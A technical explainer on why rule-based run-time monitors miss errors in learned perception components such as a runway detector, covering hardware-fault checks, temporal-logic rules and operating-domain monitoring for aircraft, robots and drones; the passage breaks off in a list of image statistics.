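# Why rule-based software monitors miss machine-learning errors, and how learned error detectors are built instead

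## What run-time monitors do and what counts as a failure

A run-time monitor observes a system in operation and triggers a response when the system becomes unsafe or produces a wrong result. Engineers build monitors into machines whose failures can injure people, such as industrial robots, cars and aircraft. Traditional monitors are rule-based. A person writes a condition on a measured quantity, such as speed or distance, and the monitor checks whether it holds. Such rules can miss errors in a learned component, such as a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training on examples, because the component can give a wrong answer while every written condition holds. Researchers have therefore developed learned error detectors, which are monitors that learn from data to flag the predictions most likely to be wrong.

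### Detection and response

A monitor must detect that something is wrong and trigger an action that keeps the system safe. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024), a survey of monitors for components that interpret sensor signals, gives the simple example of a mobile factory robot that must not collide with a human. Engineers turn this objective into a comparison between the robot's braking distance and the distance to any obstacle its laser senses. If the obstacle is too close, the robot brakes.

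The response, or fallback, has been studied less. Ferreira and colleagues observe that most work on monitors for learned components stops at raising a flag. Deciding what to do next can be harder than raising the flag. A system can switch to a simpler controller that doesn't use the learned component, but such a controller is hard to design when a camera and a neural network are the only means of finding a pedestrian. In that case, the system usually brakes hard or hands control to a person. Hard braking can be dangerous on a motorway, and the person may not have enough time to take over.

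### Faults, errors and failures

Dependability engineers distinguish between failures, errors and faults, which helps specify what a monitor has to detect. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines all three terms. A *failure* is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a *fault* is the established or supposed cause of an error. Faults can lie dormant until some input or condition activates them. Many errors never affect the delivered service, because the program overwrites the bad value or never uses it.

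The chain from fault to error to failure repeats at each level of a system. When an error reaches a component's output, that component has failed, and its failure becomes a fault for whatever receives the output. The larger system has not failed at that point, and a monitor has to act before the bad output does harm.

In machine learning, an "error" is usually a wrong prediction. Using the same chain, a dependability engineer calls a wrong prediction a failure of the learned component, and the prediction becomes an error inside the car or aircraft once the component has passed it on.

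In 2004, Avižienis and colleagues defined failure against a system's function, meaning what the system is for, rather than its written specification. A service can therefore meet its whole specification and still fail its users, which exposes a fault in the specification. Engineers can hope to find and close such gaps in conventional software, but with a neural network the gap is there from the start, because engineers use neural networks for tasks that nobody can fully specify, such as recognizing a runway from its pixels.

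### What a classifier computes

A classifier takes an input, such as an image or an email, and assigns it to one of a fixed list of classes. People collect examples and attach the correct answer, or label, to each, instead of programming the assignment themselves. A learning algorithm runs the examples through the model, a cost function measures the difference between the outputs and the labels, and the algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to reduce that difference. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) describes supervised learning this way in Issue 02 of its *Concept Paper* on machine learning (2024).

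A neural-network classifier typically ends in one raw score per class. A function called softmax turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to one. For class *i* with score *z*ᵢ, it computes e^*z*ᵢ and divides by the sum of the same quantity over all classes. Scores of 5, 2 and 0 become about 0.947, 0.047 and 0.006. The largest, 0.947, is the model's confidence score. Softmax only rescales the raw scores, so a confidence of 0.947 does not guarantee a 95% chance of being right. Ferreira and colleagues warn that the result is often overconfident.

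Checking whether a prediction is right requires the ground truth, the correct answer for that input. Labels supply it during development, but camera images arrive without labels during operation. If another device could reliably supply the answer, the system could use that device instead of the model. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 studies, describes a common substitute, in which operators watch for shifts in the inputs or in the mix of predictions and use them to estimate how well the model is doing. Such estimates can show that a model is getting worse over a period of operation, but not whether its answer to the present image is correct.

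### A runway detector

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) work with a vision-based landing system. A camera photographs the ground ahead, a neural network finds the runway in the picture, and further software computes the aircraft's position from where the runway appears. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) presents another landing pipeline, with a run-time check that rejects faulty outputs.

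Dario and colleagues use an object detector, which returns a rectangle (the bounding box), a class label (here only "runway") and a confidence score for each object it finds. A predicted box almost never matches the true box to the pixel, so a detector, unlike a classifier, needs a threshold for how close an answer must be to count as correct. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together. Most applications accept an IoU of 0.5, but the threshold for the runway is 0.7 because a misplaced box means a wrong aircraft position. A box of the right size that sits a fifth of its width too far to the left has an IoU of 0.8/1.2, or 0.67, which is high enough for most applications but too low for the runway. The model counts as wrong on an image if any box matches no runway or any runway has no matching box.

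Engineers designed the system for approaches inside a cone. The aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles out, on a path 2.2 to 3.8 degrees below the horizontal and at most 4 degrees to either side. Its roll, pitch and yaw must also stay within limits. At 140 knots, a plausible approach speed for an airliner, an aircraft crosses that range in about 75 seconds, so detection and fallback must both happen within that time.

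### Six events on one approach

The table runs six events past the detector. The last column gives a measurable sign of trouble, where one exists.

| Event | What the rest of the aircraft receives | Measurable sign |
|---|---|---|
| Crashed process | Nothing | No message arrives when one is due |
| Hung process | The last box, over and over | The output stops changing and its time stamp grows old |
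| Flipped memory bit | A box that may be fine, slightly off or absurd | The stored parameters differ from the approved copy |
| Dead camera | Whatever the network computes from a black image | All pixels have the same value |
| Approach outside the permitted angles | A box that may well be right | Position sensors give, say, 6 degrees to the side against a limit of 4 |
| Clear image, runway put in the wrong place | A confident box around a taxiway | None |

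In Avižienis and colleagues' terms, the crashed process is a silent failure, because it delivers no service at all, and the hung process is a halt, because its output has become constant. The flipped bit may come from cosmic rays, a natural fault from outside the hardware. The altered bit is a latent error until something detects it, and it may never affect a box. The dead camera's failure becomes a fault for the next component, the network, which keeps computing because it returns numbers for any array of pixels, even black ones. Engineers know how to write rules for all four problems.

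When the aircraft approaches from too far to the side, its position sensors show that it has left the conditions for which engineers built the detector, even though no part has failed.

The misplaced runway leaves no such trace. The process runs, the output arrives on time, the parameters match the approved copy, the camera delivers a sharp daylight image, and the aircraft's position and attitude lie within their limits. Yet the software downstream computes a position from a taxiway. A dependability engineer can still identify a development fault, because training left the network with parameters that give the wrong answer on this image. The fault lay dormant until the image activated it. But this diagnosis comes too late to help, and it explains little. Dario and colleagues note that one can rarely understand why a model fails on an input that resembles its training data.

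### Operating domain, training distribution and model scope

Three regions in the space of all possible inputs, here all possible images, make the difference between these events exact.

The *operating domain*, or operational design domain (ODD), contains the inputs that arise under the conditions for which engineers designed the system. These conditions are written down in advance. For the runway detector, they require that the aircraft be inside the landing cone of only one runway, that this runway have distinctive markings and be fully in view, and that the aircraft be flying in clear daylight without fog or rain. EASA uses "ODD" only for the learned component and "operational domain" for the system around it. The ODD refines the operational domain.

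The *training distribution* covers the kind of inputs the training examples came from. An *out-of-distribution (OOD) input* is unlike those examples. The boundary between the two is blurred. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened a set of small photographs by increasing factors and gave them to a network that classified 93.7% of the originals correctly. The network classified 80.4% correctly at a factor of 2 and 55.2% at a factor of 3. The definition does not specify the factor at which the photographs became out-of-distribution.

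The *model scope* is the set of inputs on which one particular model gives the correct answer. If f(x) is the model's output on input x, Ω(x) the true answer and X the set of all inputs, then the model scope is

D_f = { x ∈ X : f(x) = Ω(x) }.

For the runway detector, "equal" means that boxes and runways match one to one at an IoU of 0.7 or more. The scope has a sharp boundary, but nobody can see it during operation because the ground truth, Ω(x), is missing. The scope is also specific to one model. If engineers retrain the network, f changes and the scope probably changes too, while the operating domain stays the same. An accidental bit flip in a parameter can have the same effect, because it slightly changes the model the aircraft is using.

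*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) uses the term differently, counting an input as in scope if the network's internal representation contains the features its final stage relies on. That condition concerns how the model reaches its answer, while the definition above concerns only whether the answer is right.

The three regions overlap but are not identical. Safety authorities recommend that developers collect training data that represent the operating domain, but not all data sets do. When Dario and colleagues checked 12,212 synthetic runway images against the landing cone, only about 64% lay inside it, and they removed the rest before training. A model can also be right on inputs unlike its training data, which is called generalisation, and wrong on inputs that resemble them. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) points out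 that even the training set often contains examples that the finished model gets wrong. The image with the misplaced runway is outside the model scope, even though it is inside the operating domain and, if the training set held plenty of similar scenes, inside the training distribution too. The image from the sideways approach may well be inside the model scope despite being outside the operating domain.

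### The perfect monitor

Guérin and colleagues define the perfect monitor for a model f as the one that rejects exactly the inputs outside the model scope. With 1 for "reject" and 0 for "accept",

m*(x) = 0 if x ∈ D_f, and m*(x) = 1 otherwise.

A real monitor can fail in two ways. In a *missed error*, the model is wrong and the monitor accepts its prediction, so the false runway position reaches the rest of the aircraft. In a *false alarm*, the model is right and the monitor rejects its prediction. The pilots then have to take over from a detector that was working, which reduces the system's availability, its readiness to deliver correct service.

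By this standard, a monitor that enforces the landing cone raises a false alarm when it rejects the sideways approach if the box was right. This can seem unfair, since the monitor worked as its designers intended. The detector arguably should not have been operating there at all, which is a good reason to keep the rule. But the aircraft still lost a correct output, and applying the same standard to every monitor lets engineers compare very different kinds.

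The standard also treats all errors the same, whatever their consequences. Ferreira and colleagues remark that a car that mistakes a tree for a street lamp may drive exactly as before, while one that misses a pedestrian may kill someone. The perfect monitor rejects both predictions because both are errors by the learned component. How much harm each error can do is a separate question about the whole system.

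We can't expect to build the perfect monitor, m*. If a classifier had only two classes, for example, the other class would be correct whenever m* rejected an answer. The classifier and monitor together would never make a mistake, so building m* would mean solving the original task. On labelled test data, however, the labels supply Ω(x), so an engineer can work out what m* would have done on each example and count how often a real monitor did something different.

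## Writing rules that catch hardware faults and crashes

A crashed process, a hung process, a flipped memory bit and a dead camera each leave a measurable sign. Engineers wrote rules to detect such signs long before aircraft or cars carried neural networks. Most of those rules don't depend on what the monitored program computes, so they work on the runway detector with little change.

### Watchdogs and heartbeats

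A watchdog is a timer that counts down while a program runs. The program must reset the count at regular intervals. If the program crashes or hangs, the count reaches zero and the watchdog triggers a response, usually a restart. A heartbeat serves the same purpose between devices. The program sends a short message at a fixed rate, and another device raises an alarm when the messages stop.

Suppose the runway detector delivers ten boxes a second and the monitor raises an alarm after 0.3 seconds of silence. At 140 knots, the aircraft covers about 22 metres in that time. A shorter limit would give an earlier alarm but also more false alarms, because a healthy program is sometimes late. The monitor will miss a hang in the part of the program that runs the network if another part sends the heartbeats, and the system will keep using the last box. Engineers can prevent this by attaching the camera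 image's time stamp to each box and rejecting boxes that are too old.

Sotiropoulos, Neu and colleagues (2026), in *RTL Fault Injection of a Deployed Graph Neural Network Trigger*, measured how much the placement of such checks matters. They used fault injection, deliberately flipping 1.44 million bits in a simulated chip and counting how many of these faults the checks caught. The chip comes from the Belle II particle-physics experiment, where a neural network helps decide within microseconds which collisions to record. The original design had a watchdog inside the network block and a format check at the chip's output. The researchers then applied further checks to the same simulations, at the points where one processing stage hands data to the next. Data normally pass these points every 125 nanoseconds. Under the new rule, a stage counted as dead after 2 microseconds without data.

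The estimated mean time to failure for the whole design fell from 110.4 to 44.1 microseconds because the new checks detected a stall where it began, while the old ones often detected it only after its effects reached the output. The chip did not fail more often. The researchers injected faults far faster than real radiation would cause them, so the comparison between the two sets of checks is more informative than the times.

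### Error-correcting memory and checksums

A program usually keeps running after a bit flips in its memory, so a watchdog may never fire. The simplest protection is a parity bit, an extra bit that makes the number of ones in a block even. One flip makes the number odd, which reveals the error but not its position, and a second flip makes the number even again, which hides both errors. Error-correcting memory stores several parity bits, each computed over a different selection of data bits. If a single bit flips, the combination of failed parity checks identifies it, and the memory flips it back.

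*RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026) describes the version common in graphics processors, the chips that run most large neural networks. Each block has 256 data bits and 16 parity bits. The code corrects any single flipped bit and detects any two. The 16 parity checks can produce 65,536 combinations of results, and the code reserves 272 of them for single flips, one for each stored bit. A larger error therefore looks like a single flip only about 0.4% of the time. In nearly all other cases, the memory reports an error it cannot correct.

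Such a report still leaves the system without its data. Ko and colleagues cite a 54-day training run of Meta's language model Llama 3 on 16,384 processors. Uncorrectable memory errors interrupted it 72 times, or once every 18 hours on average. A data centre can restart the run from a saved copy, but an aircraft on final approach needs another fallback.

A checksum condenses a whole file or memory area into one short number. Engineers can compute it for the runway network's approved parameters before the flight, and the monitor can recompute it at intervals and compare the two. A related method tests the network's behaviour by running a known input through it and comparing the result with the expected one. *LM-Fix* (2025) reports that, in tests with 500,000 fault injections per model, this method detected more than 99% of single bit flips in language models in some configurations with long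 test inputs. With both methods, the system may use a damaged network between checks.

Memory protection also doesn't catch a bit flip that happens while the processor is calculating. Column sums can reveal such errors in matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a neural network's work. If C = AB, the column sums of C must equal the column sums of A multiplied by B. Let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The product C has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), with column sums of 62 and 72. The column sums of A are 4 and 6, and multiplying them by B also gives 62 and 72. If a fault changes the 50 to 114, the second sum becomes 136 and the check fails. For large matrices, this check takes far less computation than repeating the multiplication.

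Real networks compute with rounded numbers, so the two results differ slightly even when nothing is wrong. Engineers have to allow some difference, so the check can miss small errors. *Calibrating the Checksum* (2026) set a target of detecting 90% of flips in exponent bits, which determine a number's order of magnitude, with less than one false alarm per million multiplications. The check caught 304 of 400, or 76%.

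### Lockstep processors

Two processors in lockstep run the same program on the same inputs while a comparator checks that their outputs agree. A mismatch shows that one processor has made an error, but not which one. With three processors, a majority vote can also supply the correct output.

The extra hardware takes up chip area. *From Characterization to Microarchitecture* (2026) compared protection methods for a neural-network chip at equal chip area. Duplication had a performance overhead of 20 to 132%, while checks tailored to the chip's arithmetic still detected more than 98% of errors. Sotiropoulos and colleagues note that a triplicated version of the Belle II design would not fit on its chip. Some systems save hardware by repeating a calculation on the same processor. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) proposes this for the first word or word fragment of a language model's answer,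 because an error there can change everything that follows. If the two results differ, the system discards them and starts again. This works for temporary faults, but a permanent defect may corrupt both results in the same way.

The comparator can fail too. *Safe-NEureka* (2026) tested a redundant neural-network chip for satellites by injecting 100,000 faults per scenario. The failures that still reached memory came from faults in the voting circuits and the error-correction logic.

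Lockstep can only reveal a difference between the copies. If both run the same faulty software, they produce the same wrong result and the comparator detects no error. For example, two copies of the runway network would put their boxes around the same taxiway.

### Range and plausibility checks

A monitor can also reject sensor readings that cannot be true. A range check compares a reading with fixed limits, such as the lowest and highest temperatures the sensor can measure. A rate check compares consecutive readings. At 140 knots an aircraft moves about 7 metres in a tenth of a second, so if its reported position jumps by 200 metres in that time, the reading is wrong. A cross-check compares readings from two sensors that measure the same quantity, such as two altimeters.

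To catch the dead camera, engineers can require that the pixels not all have the same value. A camera frozen on its last picture would pass this test, so they can add a second rule that consecutive images must differ, since even a working camera pointed at a still scene produces some noise.

A monitor can respond to a fault without stopping the system completely. *Safety Monitoring for Autonomous Systems* (Masson, 2019) describes a design that adjusts the safety distance when a distance sensor is faulty. But plausible readings can still be wrong. An altimeter that reads 20 metres too high may pass its range and rate checks, and only a second altimeter would expose the error.

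### Run-time verification

Many requirements concern the order and timing of events, and run-time verification is a general method for checking them. Engineers write the requirement as a property in a formal language, and a program translates it into a monitor. They also equip the system to report the relevant events or values as it runs. The monitor reads the resulting sequence of states, called a trace, and returns a verdict on whether the system satisfies the property.

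Masson contrasts run-time verification, which examines only the current execution, with model checking, which examines every possible execution of a model of the system. Run-time verification therefore doesn't need a complete model and can handle systems with too many states for model checking, but its verdict doesn't cover what the system might do in future executions.

Engineers often write such properties in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. The two most common are G ("always") and F ("eventually"). Signal temporal logic also allows numerical conditions and time limits. The runway detector's timing rule, for example, becomes

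G ( image arrives → F[0, 0.3] box arrives ),

which means that a box message must follow every image within 0.3 seconds. The same language can express rules about the network's outputs, such as how far a box may move between images. Schirmer (2026), in *Specifying Monitors for autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, shows how aviation safety documents map to monitoring of this kind.

Signal temporal logic can also give a margin, or robustness, which indicates how far the system is from violating the property. Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković (2025), in *RTAMT*, present a software library that computes it from these rules:

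- For the condition x > c, the margin is x − c.
- For "not A", it is the margin of A with the sign reversed.
- For "A or B", it is the larger of the two margins, and for "A and B" the smaller.
- For "always A", it is the smallest margin of A over the period, and for "eventually A" the largest.

In one of their examples, a controlled quantity must always stay at or below 1.1. One run peaks at 1.052 and satisfies this rule with a margin of +0.048. Another peaks at 1.298 and violates it with a margin of −0.198. A yes-or-no monitor would give the first run the same result as one that never came near the limit.

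Another example requires a grant signal to reach 3 within five time units whenever a request signal reaches 3. "If A then B" means "not A, or B", so its margin is the larger of the margins for "not A" and "B". Suppose the request rises to 6. If the grant also reaches 6 in time, the margin is the larger of −3 and +3, which is +3. If the grant only reaches 1, the margin is the larger of −3 and −2, which is −2. The margin is also positive when the situation the rule covers never arises. For example, if the request never exceeds 2, the margin is at least +1 whatever the grant does.

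A running monitor cannot read future values, so the library rewrites the property to look backwards, checking whether a grant has followed a request made five time units ago. The verdict can come up to five units late. When a monitor must prevent an accident, engineers have to include this delay in its reaction time.

### From a hazard to a rule

Engineers can write rules in temporal logic, but they still have to decide which rules the system needs. *SMOF* (Machin, Guiochet and colleagues, 2018) presents a Safety Monitoring Framework that uses formal verification to generate the rules from a hazard analysis. Masson applied the framework to a robot that the French company Sterela was developing to measure the brightness of runway lights at night.

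The analysis combined each step of the robot's mission with guide words such as "no" and "other than". For example, combining "load the map" with "other than" describes a robot that has loaded the wrong map and may drive into a prohibited area. The method generated 1,623 deviations, from which Masson extracted ten serious hazards. A monitor could address four of them: excessive speed, loss of the robot's position, entry into a prohibited zone, and collision. The other six required operating rules or changes to the mechanical structure.

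Engineers then turn each hazard into a safety invariant, a condition that must always hold. For excessive speed, the invariant is v < v_max. A monitor that waits until this condition fails is too late, so engineers place a margin below the limit. This divides the robot's states into three groups:

| State | Speed | Monitor's action |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Below v_max minus the margin | None |
| Warning | Between that value and v_max | Apply the brakes |
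| Catastrophic | v_max or more | Too late |

The margin must cover the worst case, including the robot's inertia and the time needed to detect the problem. The intervention, here braking, must block every path from the warning states to the catastrophic ones.

A monitor that never released the brakes would satisfy every such invariant. The framework therefore also requires permissiveness, meaning the robot must still be able to reach the states it needs for its work. In the strict version, the robot must be able to get from any non-catastrophic state to any other. A software tool searches for combinations of interventions that meet both requirements.

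The two requirements can conflict. When the robot came too close to a prohibited zone, the only available intervention was a full stop, which left it stranded, so the tool found no solution under strict permissiveness. Masson had to relax the requirement and accept that a person would move the robot away. Preventing collisions was even harder, because the robot had to pass its sensor 15 to 20 centimetres above the lights without hitting them, while staying away from people. Its two original laser sensors could not distinguish a low lamp from a person. The solution needed a third sensor and a new intervention that limits right turns when a lamp is near the measuring arm.

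A more realistic collision model, with several obstacles at once, had 94 warning states, and the tool could not find a strategy in a reasonable time. Masson wrote one by hand, and the model checker confirmed that it was safe and permissive. Checking a proposed rule can therefore be feasible even when the tool cannot generate one.

### A braking rule

The size of a margin is often a matter of simple physics. Consider a robot that drives at v = 2 m/s and brakes at a = 2 m/s². It needs a reaction time t of 0.25 seconds between the laser measurement and the start of braking. The distance it needs to stop is

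d = vt + v²/(2a) = 0.5 m + 1 m = 1.5 m.

The rule must therefore fire before the gap to an obstacle falls to 1.5 metres. At twice the speed, the stopping distance rises to 5 metres, so engineers should let the threshold depend on speed. In signal temporal logic, with distances in metres and speeds in metres per second, the rule is

G ( gap − 0.25v − v²/4 > 0 ).

At 2 m/s and a gap of 2.1 metres, the margin is 0.6 metres.

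This calculation assumes that the obstacle stands still. The robot takes 1.25 seconds to stop, and a person walking towards it at 5 km/h, the speed Masson assumes for pedestrians, covers about 1.7 metres in that time, so the threshold would have to be about 3.2 metres. The calculation also assumes that the laser detects the obstacle before the gap reaches the threshold. If someone steps out from behind a shelf 1 metre ahead, the rule fires immediately, but the robot still hits the person at about 1.4 m/s.

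### Four conditions for a reliable rule

Rules like this one work when engineers can write down the property and measure its variables, the measurements do not depend on the monitored part, and the monitor is simple enough to verify.

A collision-avoidance rule is easy to write because it depends only on distance and speed, but measuring them can be harder. Masson recounts how a security robot in a Californian shopping centre drove into a toddler in 2016. The child had fallen to the ground, and the robot failed to detect him. A correct braking rule would not have helped without a measurement of the distance to him. In the Sterela project, Masson advised against relying on the robot to drive itself off the runway in an emergency, partly because nobody could measure its battery charge precisely enough.

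A monitor should be independent of the controller because, if it uses the controller's data, it is affected by the same errors. Suppose a robot finds people with a camera and a neural network, and the braking rule takes its distances from that network. If the network misses a person, the calculated gap stays large and the rule does not trigger braking. Measuring distances with a separate laser avoids this problem. Masson also describes a tour-guide robot whose monitor ran on its own hardware, so faults in the main software could not affect it.

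An independent monitor is often the last barrier before an accident, so engineers keep it simple and require it to be highly reliable. The braking rule needs only two measurements and one formula, so an engineer can test it across the whole range of speeds and gaps. Testing a network that thoroughly is impossible because it takes in millions of pixels.

### Limits on a neural network's activations

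Range checks also work inside a neural network, where they can catch hardware faults that corrupt a prediction without causing a crash. Watchdogs and crash handlers miss these silent errors. Many faults do cause crashes, however. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) found that flipping middle-order bits in language-model calculations caused detected failures in 17 to 33.4% of cases and silently wrong results in 0.3 to 1.15%.

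The most damaging bit flips tend to produce very large numbers. Computers store each number in a network as a sign, an exponent and a fraction. Ko and colleagues calculate that in a common 16-bit format, flipping the highest exponent bit turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸, whereas flipping a fraction bit changes a number by at most half its size. Most of a network's parameters are close to zero, so their highest exponent bit is 0. Flipping it to 1 makes the number enormous, and the error spreads through later layers.

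Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, used this to detect faults. They ran about 143,000 training images through three image classifiers and recorded the smallest and largest activations, the intermediate values that each layer passes on. People chose the form of this rule and took its limits from these values. The researchers then flipped one random bit per image, in either a weight (a stored parameter) or an activation. Only 1.3 to 2.4% of the flips silently changed a correct prediction to a wrong one. In the table, recall is the share of these harmful flips that pushed an activation outside its limits. Precision is the share of alarms that came from runs with a changed prediction, excluding runs that produced invalid numbers.

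| Network | Recall, weights | Precision, weights | Recall, activations | Precision, activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 1.0 | 0.980 |
| VGG-16 | 0.997 | 0.999 | 1.0 | 0.820 |
| AlexNet | 0.989 | 1.0 | 0.994 | 0.913 |

The check missed almost no harmful flips. Its false alarms came mostly from flips in activations that exceeded a limit without changing the answer.

The same limits can also correct some of the errors. When Geissler and colleagues set every out-of-range activation to zero, silent errors fell by a factor of more than 38. In a test with traffic-camera images, the most common dangerous mistake after a single bit flip in an activation was classifying a pedestrian as background. Setting out-of-range activations to zero prevented more than 91% of these cases. *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (2020) reports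 that a similar method cut silent errors from 14.92% to 0.44% in classifiers and from 23.76% to 2.49% in networks that steer cars.

These results may not carry over to every type of network. *BARE-AI* (2026), which uses monitors built into the hardware, detected more than 97% of small random bit-flip faults in convolutional networks, the type Geissler and colleagues tested. For transformers, the type used in language models, its detection rate ranged from 74% to 93%.

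High recall on bit flips also does not show that a monitor can detect the mistakes a network makes without a hardware fault. Geissler and colleagues checked that their limits raised no alarm on any test image when the hardware was fault-free, so the limits missed every one of those images that the network misclassified.

*TERMon* (Sateesan and Dushku, 2026) tested the same monitor on hardware faults and difficult inputs. The monitor checks eight quantities, taken from the input, the activations and the output, against ranges typical of the predicted class, with limits set for a false-alarm rate of about 1%. It reliably detected damaged parameters that reduced the network's accuracy, because the damage persisted and alarms accumulated over consecutive images. A single unusual or deliberately manipulated image gives the monitor only one chance to detect it, and the eight quantities largely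 did not distinguish such images from normal ones.

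## Checking that inputs lie inside the operating domain and resemble the training data

The runway detector's hardware can work perfectly while the aircraft flies in conditions the detector wasn't designed for. Engineers can guard against this by comparing the current conditions with the written operating domain. They can also compare each image with the network's training images, using limits that a program derives from those images.

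### Specifying the domain

SAE International, an engineering society, introduced the idea of an operating domain in a standard for automated driving. The domain covers restrictions such as road type, weather and time of day. A later standard, ISO 34503, distinguishes it from the conditions that a vehicle may meet. Nobody can list all those conditions, so designers choose a domain within them and must ensure that the system is off outside it. A domain monitor can do this during operation.

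*How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (Cappi, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) defines the operating domain of the landing system that Dario and colleagues later monitored. It starts with six parameters based on aviation standards. It gives the aircraft's position relative to the aiming point, a marked spot 300 metres beyond the start of the runway.

| Parameter | Permitted range | Meaning |
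|---|---|---|
| Along-track distance | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles | Distance to the aiming point along the runway's centreline |
| Vertical path angle | 2.2 to 3.8 degrees | Steepness of the line down to the aiming point |
| Lateral path angle | −4 to 4 degrees | Deviation from the centreline, seen from the aiming point |
| Yaw | −10 to 10 degrees | Direction of the nose relative to the runway |
| Pitch | −8 to 0 degrees | Tilt of the nose below the horizontal |
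| Roll | −10 to 10 degrees | Sideways tilt of the wings |

Each row becomes a range check. To get one margin for the whole domain, engineers can divide each distance from a limit by half the width of its range and take the smallest result. The division removes the units, so the margins can be compared. An aircraft at a lateral angle of 3 degrees and a roll of 9 degrees has scaled margins of 0.25 and 0.1, so roll is closer to its limit.

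The ranges describe a cone, so the permitted space shrinks as the aircraft descends. A lateral angle of 4 degrees allows about 390 metres to either side at 3 nautical miles, but only about 10 metres at 0.08 nautical miles. A 5-metre sideways error in the measured position changes the calculated angle by only 0.05 degrees at the farther distance, but by 1.9 degrees at the nearer one, almost half the permitted deviation. The monitor therefore needs much more accurate position measurements close to the runway.

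Cappi and colleagues added the domain's other conditions as the design progressed. They allowed only one runway's cone at a time because an object detector can't determine which of two parallel runways the aircraft should land on. They required clear daylight because Google Earth Studio, which generated their training images, could not produce bad weather or realistic night scenes. That reason no longer applied once they added a flight simulator as a second source of images. A domain's boundary can reflect the data that developers had, as well as the conditions in which the task is hard.

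### Conditions that sensors can and cannot check

Dario and colleagues assume that a satellite receiver supplies the aircraft's position and that inertial sensors supply its attitude. The position must not come from the vision system, because if that system mistakenly drew a box around a taxiway, the position calculated from the box could still be inside the cone.

Their monitor checks only the cone, because their images came without information about weather or lighting. An aircraft has other sources it could use:

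| Condition | Possible check without interpreting the image | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the landing cone | Position, attitude and stored runway coordinates | Position errors close to the runway |
| Inside the cone of only one runway | The same data for all nearby runways | A runway missing from the database |
| Distinctive markings | Airport database | Worn or snow-covered markings |
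| Clear daylight | Clock, position and airport weather report | A patch of fog on the approach |
| Runway fully in view | Calculated position of the runway in the image | Anything between the camera and the runway |

The calculation in the last row uses the camera's geometry. One matrix converts the runway corners' coordinates into positions relative to the camera, and another projects those positions onto the image. For a simple camera with a focal length of *f* pixels, a point *X* metres to the side and *Z* metres ahead appears *fX*/*Z* pixels from the centre. If all four corners fall within the frame, the camera is pointing at the whole runway.

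But a vehicle, a cloud or part of the cockpit may still hide part of the runway. To detect this, a monitor would have to find the runway and recognize that part of it is missing, which is at least as hard as the network's own task. Cappi and colleagues list the features people use to identify a runway, including its four-sided shape, clear border and main markings. A rule could require all of them, but the monitor would first have to recognize each one. The markings are also invisible from far away, where a stretch of motorway can look much like a runway.

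When no sensor measures a condition directly, a monitor may be able to infer it. *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* presents a method for learning a monitor that predicts from a sequence of observations whether the system is about to leave its domain. Such a monitor may cover conditions that are hard to write as range checks, but its predictions can be wrong.

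### A flight test of domain monitoring

In *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025) tested a domain monitor in flight. Their example is an air taxi that must not land while people are on the landing pad. A camera photographs the ground below, and a neural network draws a box around each person. In the test, a six-rotor drone stood in for the taxi and mannequins for the people.

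The researchers set wide limits for the aircraft and narrower ones for the network, based on its training data and their own engineering judgement.

| Quantity | Aircraft | Network | Source of the measurement | Effect on the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 0 to 100 m | 20 to 50 m | Satellite altitude minus the ground height on a terrain map | Size of a person in pixels |
| Speed | 0 to 15 m/s | 0 to 10 m/s | Flight controller | Motion blur |
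| Camera angle | −45 to 45 degrees | −10 to 10 degrees | Aircraft's attitude | Shape of a person seen from above |
| Location | Airfield | Four overlapping zones, one for each phase of the mission | Satellite position | Background |

Setting a separate range for each parameter can be too simple, because parameters can interact. Blur from forward motion depends on speed divided by height, so an aircraft flying at 10 m/s gets 2.5 times as much blur at 20 metres as at 50 metres, yet both flights satisfy the limits in the table. EASA's definition of the operating domain allows the range of one parameter to depend on the value of another.

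The drone recorded 6,993 images over twelve flights. Torens and colleagues labelled 587 of them by hand, which contained 684 mannequins, and compared the labels with the network's boxes. Across all flights, 74% of the boxes were correct and the network found 51% of the mannequins. For images taken within the limits on height, speed and camera angle, those figures were 96% and 87%.

This is good evidence that the network works better inside its domain, but weaker evidence for the exact limits. Six of the twelve flights were designed to break at least one limit, some by a wide margin, such as a height of 80 metres or a camera tilt of 45 degrees, so the comparison doesn't show whether the network does worse at 55 metres than at 45. The network missed 13% of the mannequins inside its domain, where the monitor raises no alarm, and a missed person is the more dangerous error here. The aircraft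 can hover and take more pictures, which helps if the network doesn't miss the same person each time.

The monitor displayed its results to an operator, whom the researchers regard as the fallback, and did not control the drone. The researchers suggest warning the pilot before the aircraft reaches a limit and showing how many images the monitor has rejected in the last 30 seconds. An automatic response would also have to avoid turning the network on and off repeatedly, which small changes in height could cause if the drone hovers at about 50 metres. Engineers can prevent this by turning the network off above 50 metres and back on only below, say, 48.

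### Limits on image statistics

Checks on height and speed don't reveal a dirty lens or an overexposed picture. EASA's guidance asks developers to monitor both the range and the distribution of a learned component's inputs. Torens and colleagues interviewed experts on machine perception and chose four properties, each scaled from 0 to 1:

- Brightness is the average grey value of the pixels. It reveals underexposure and overexposure.
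- Saturation is the average strength of the colours, which can fall in haze.
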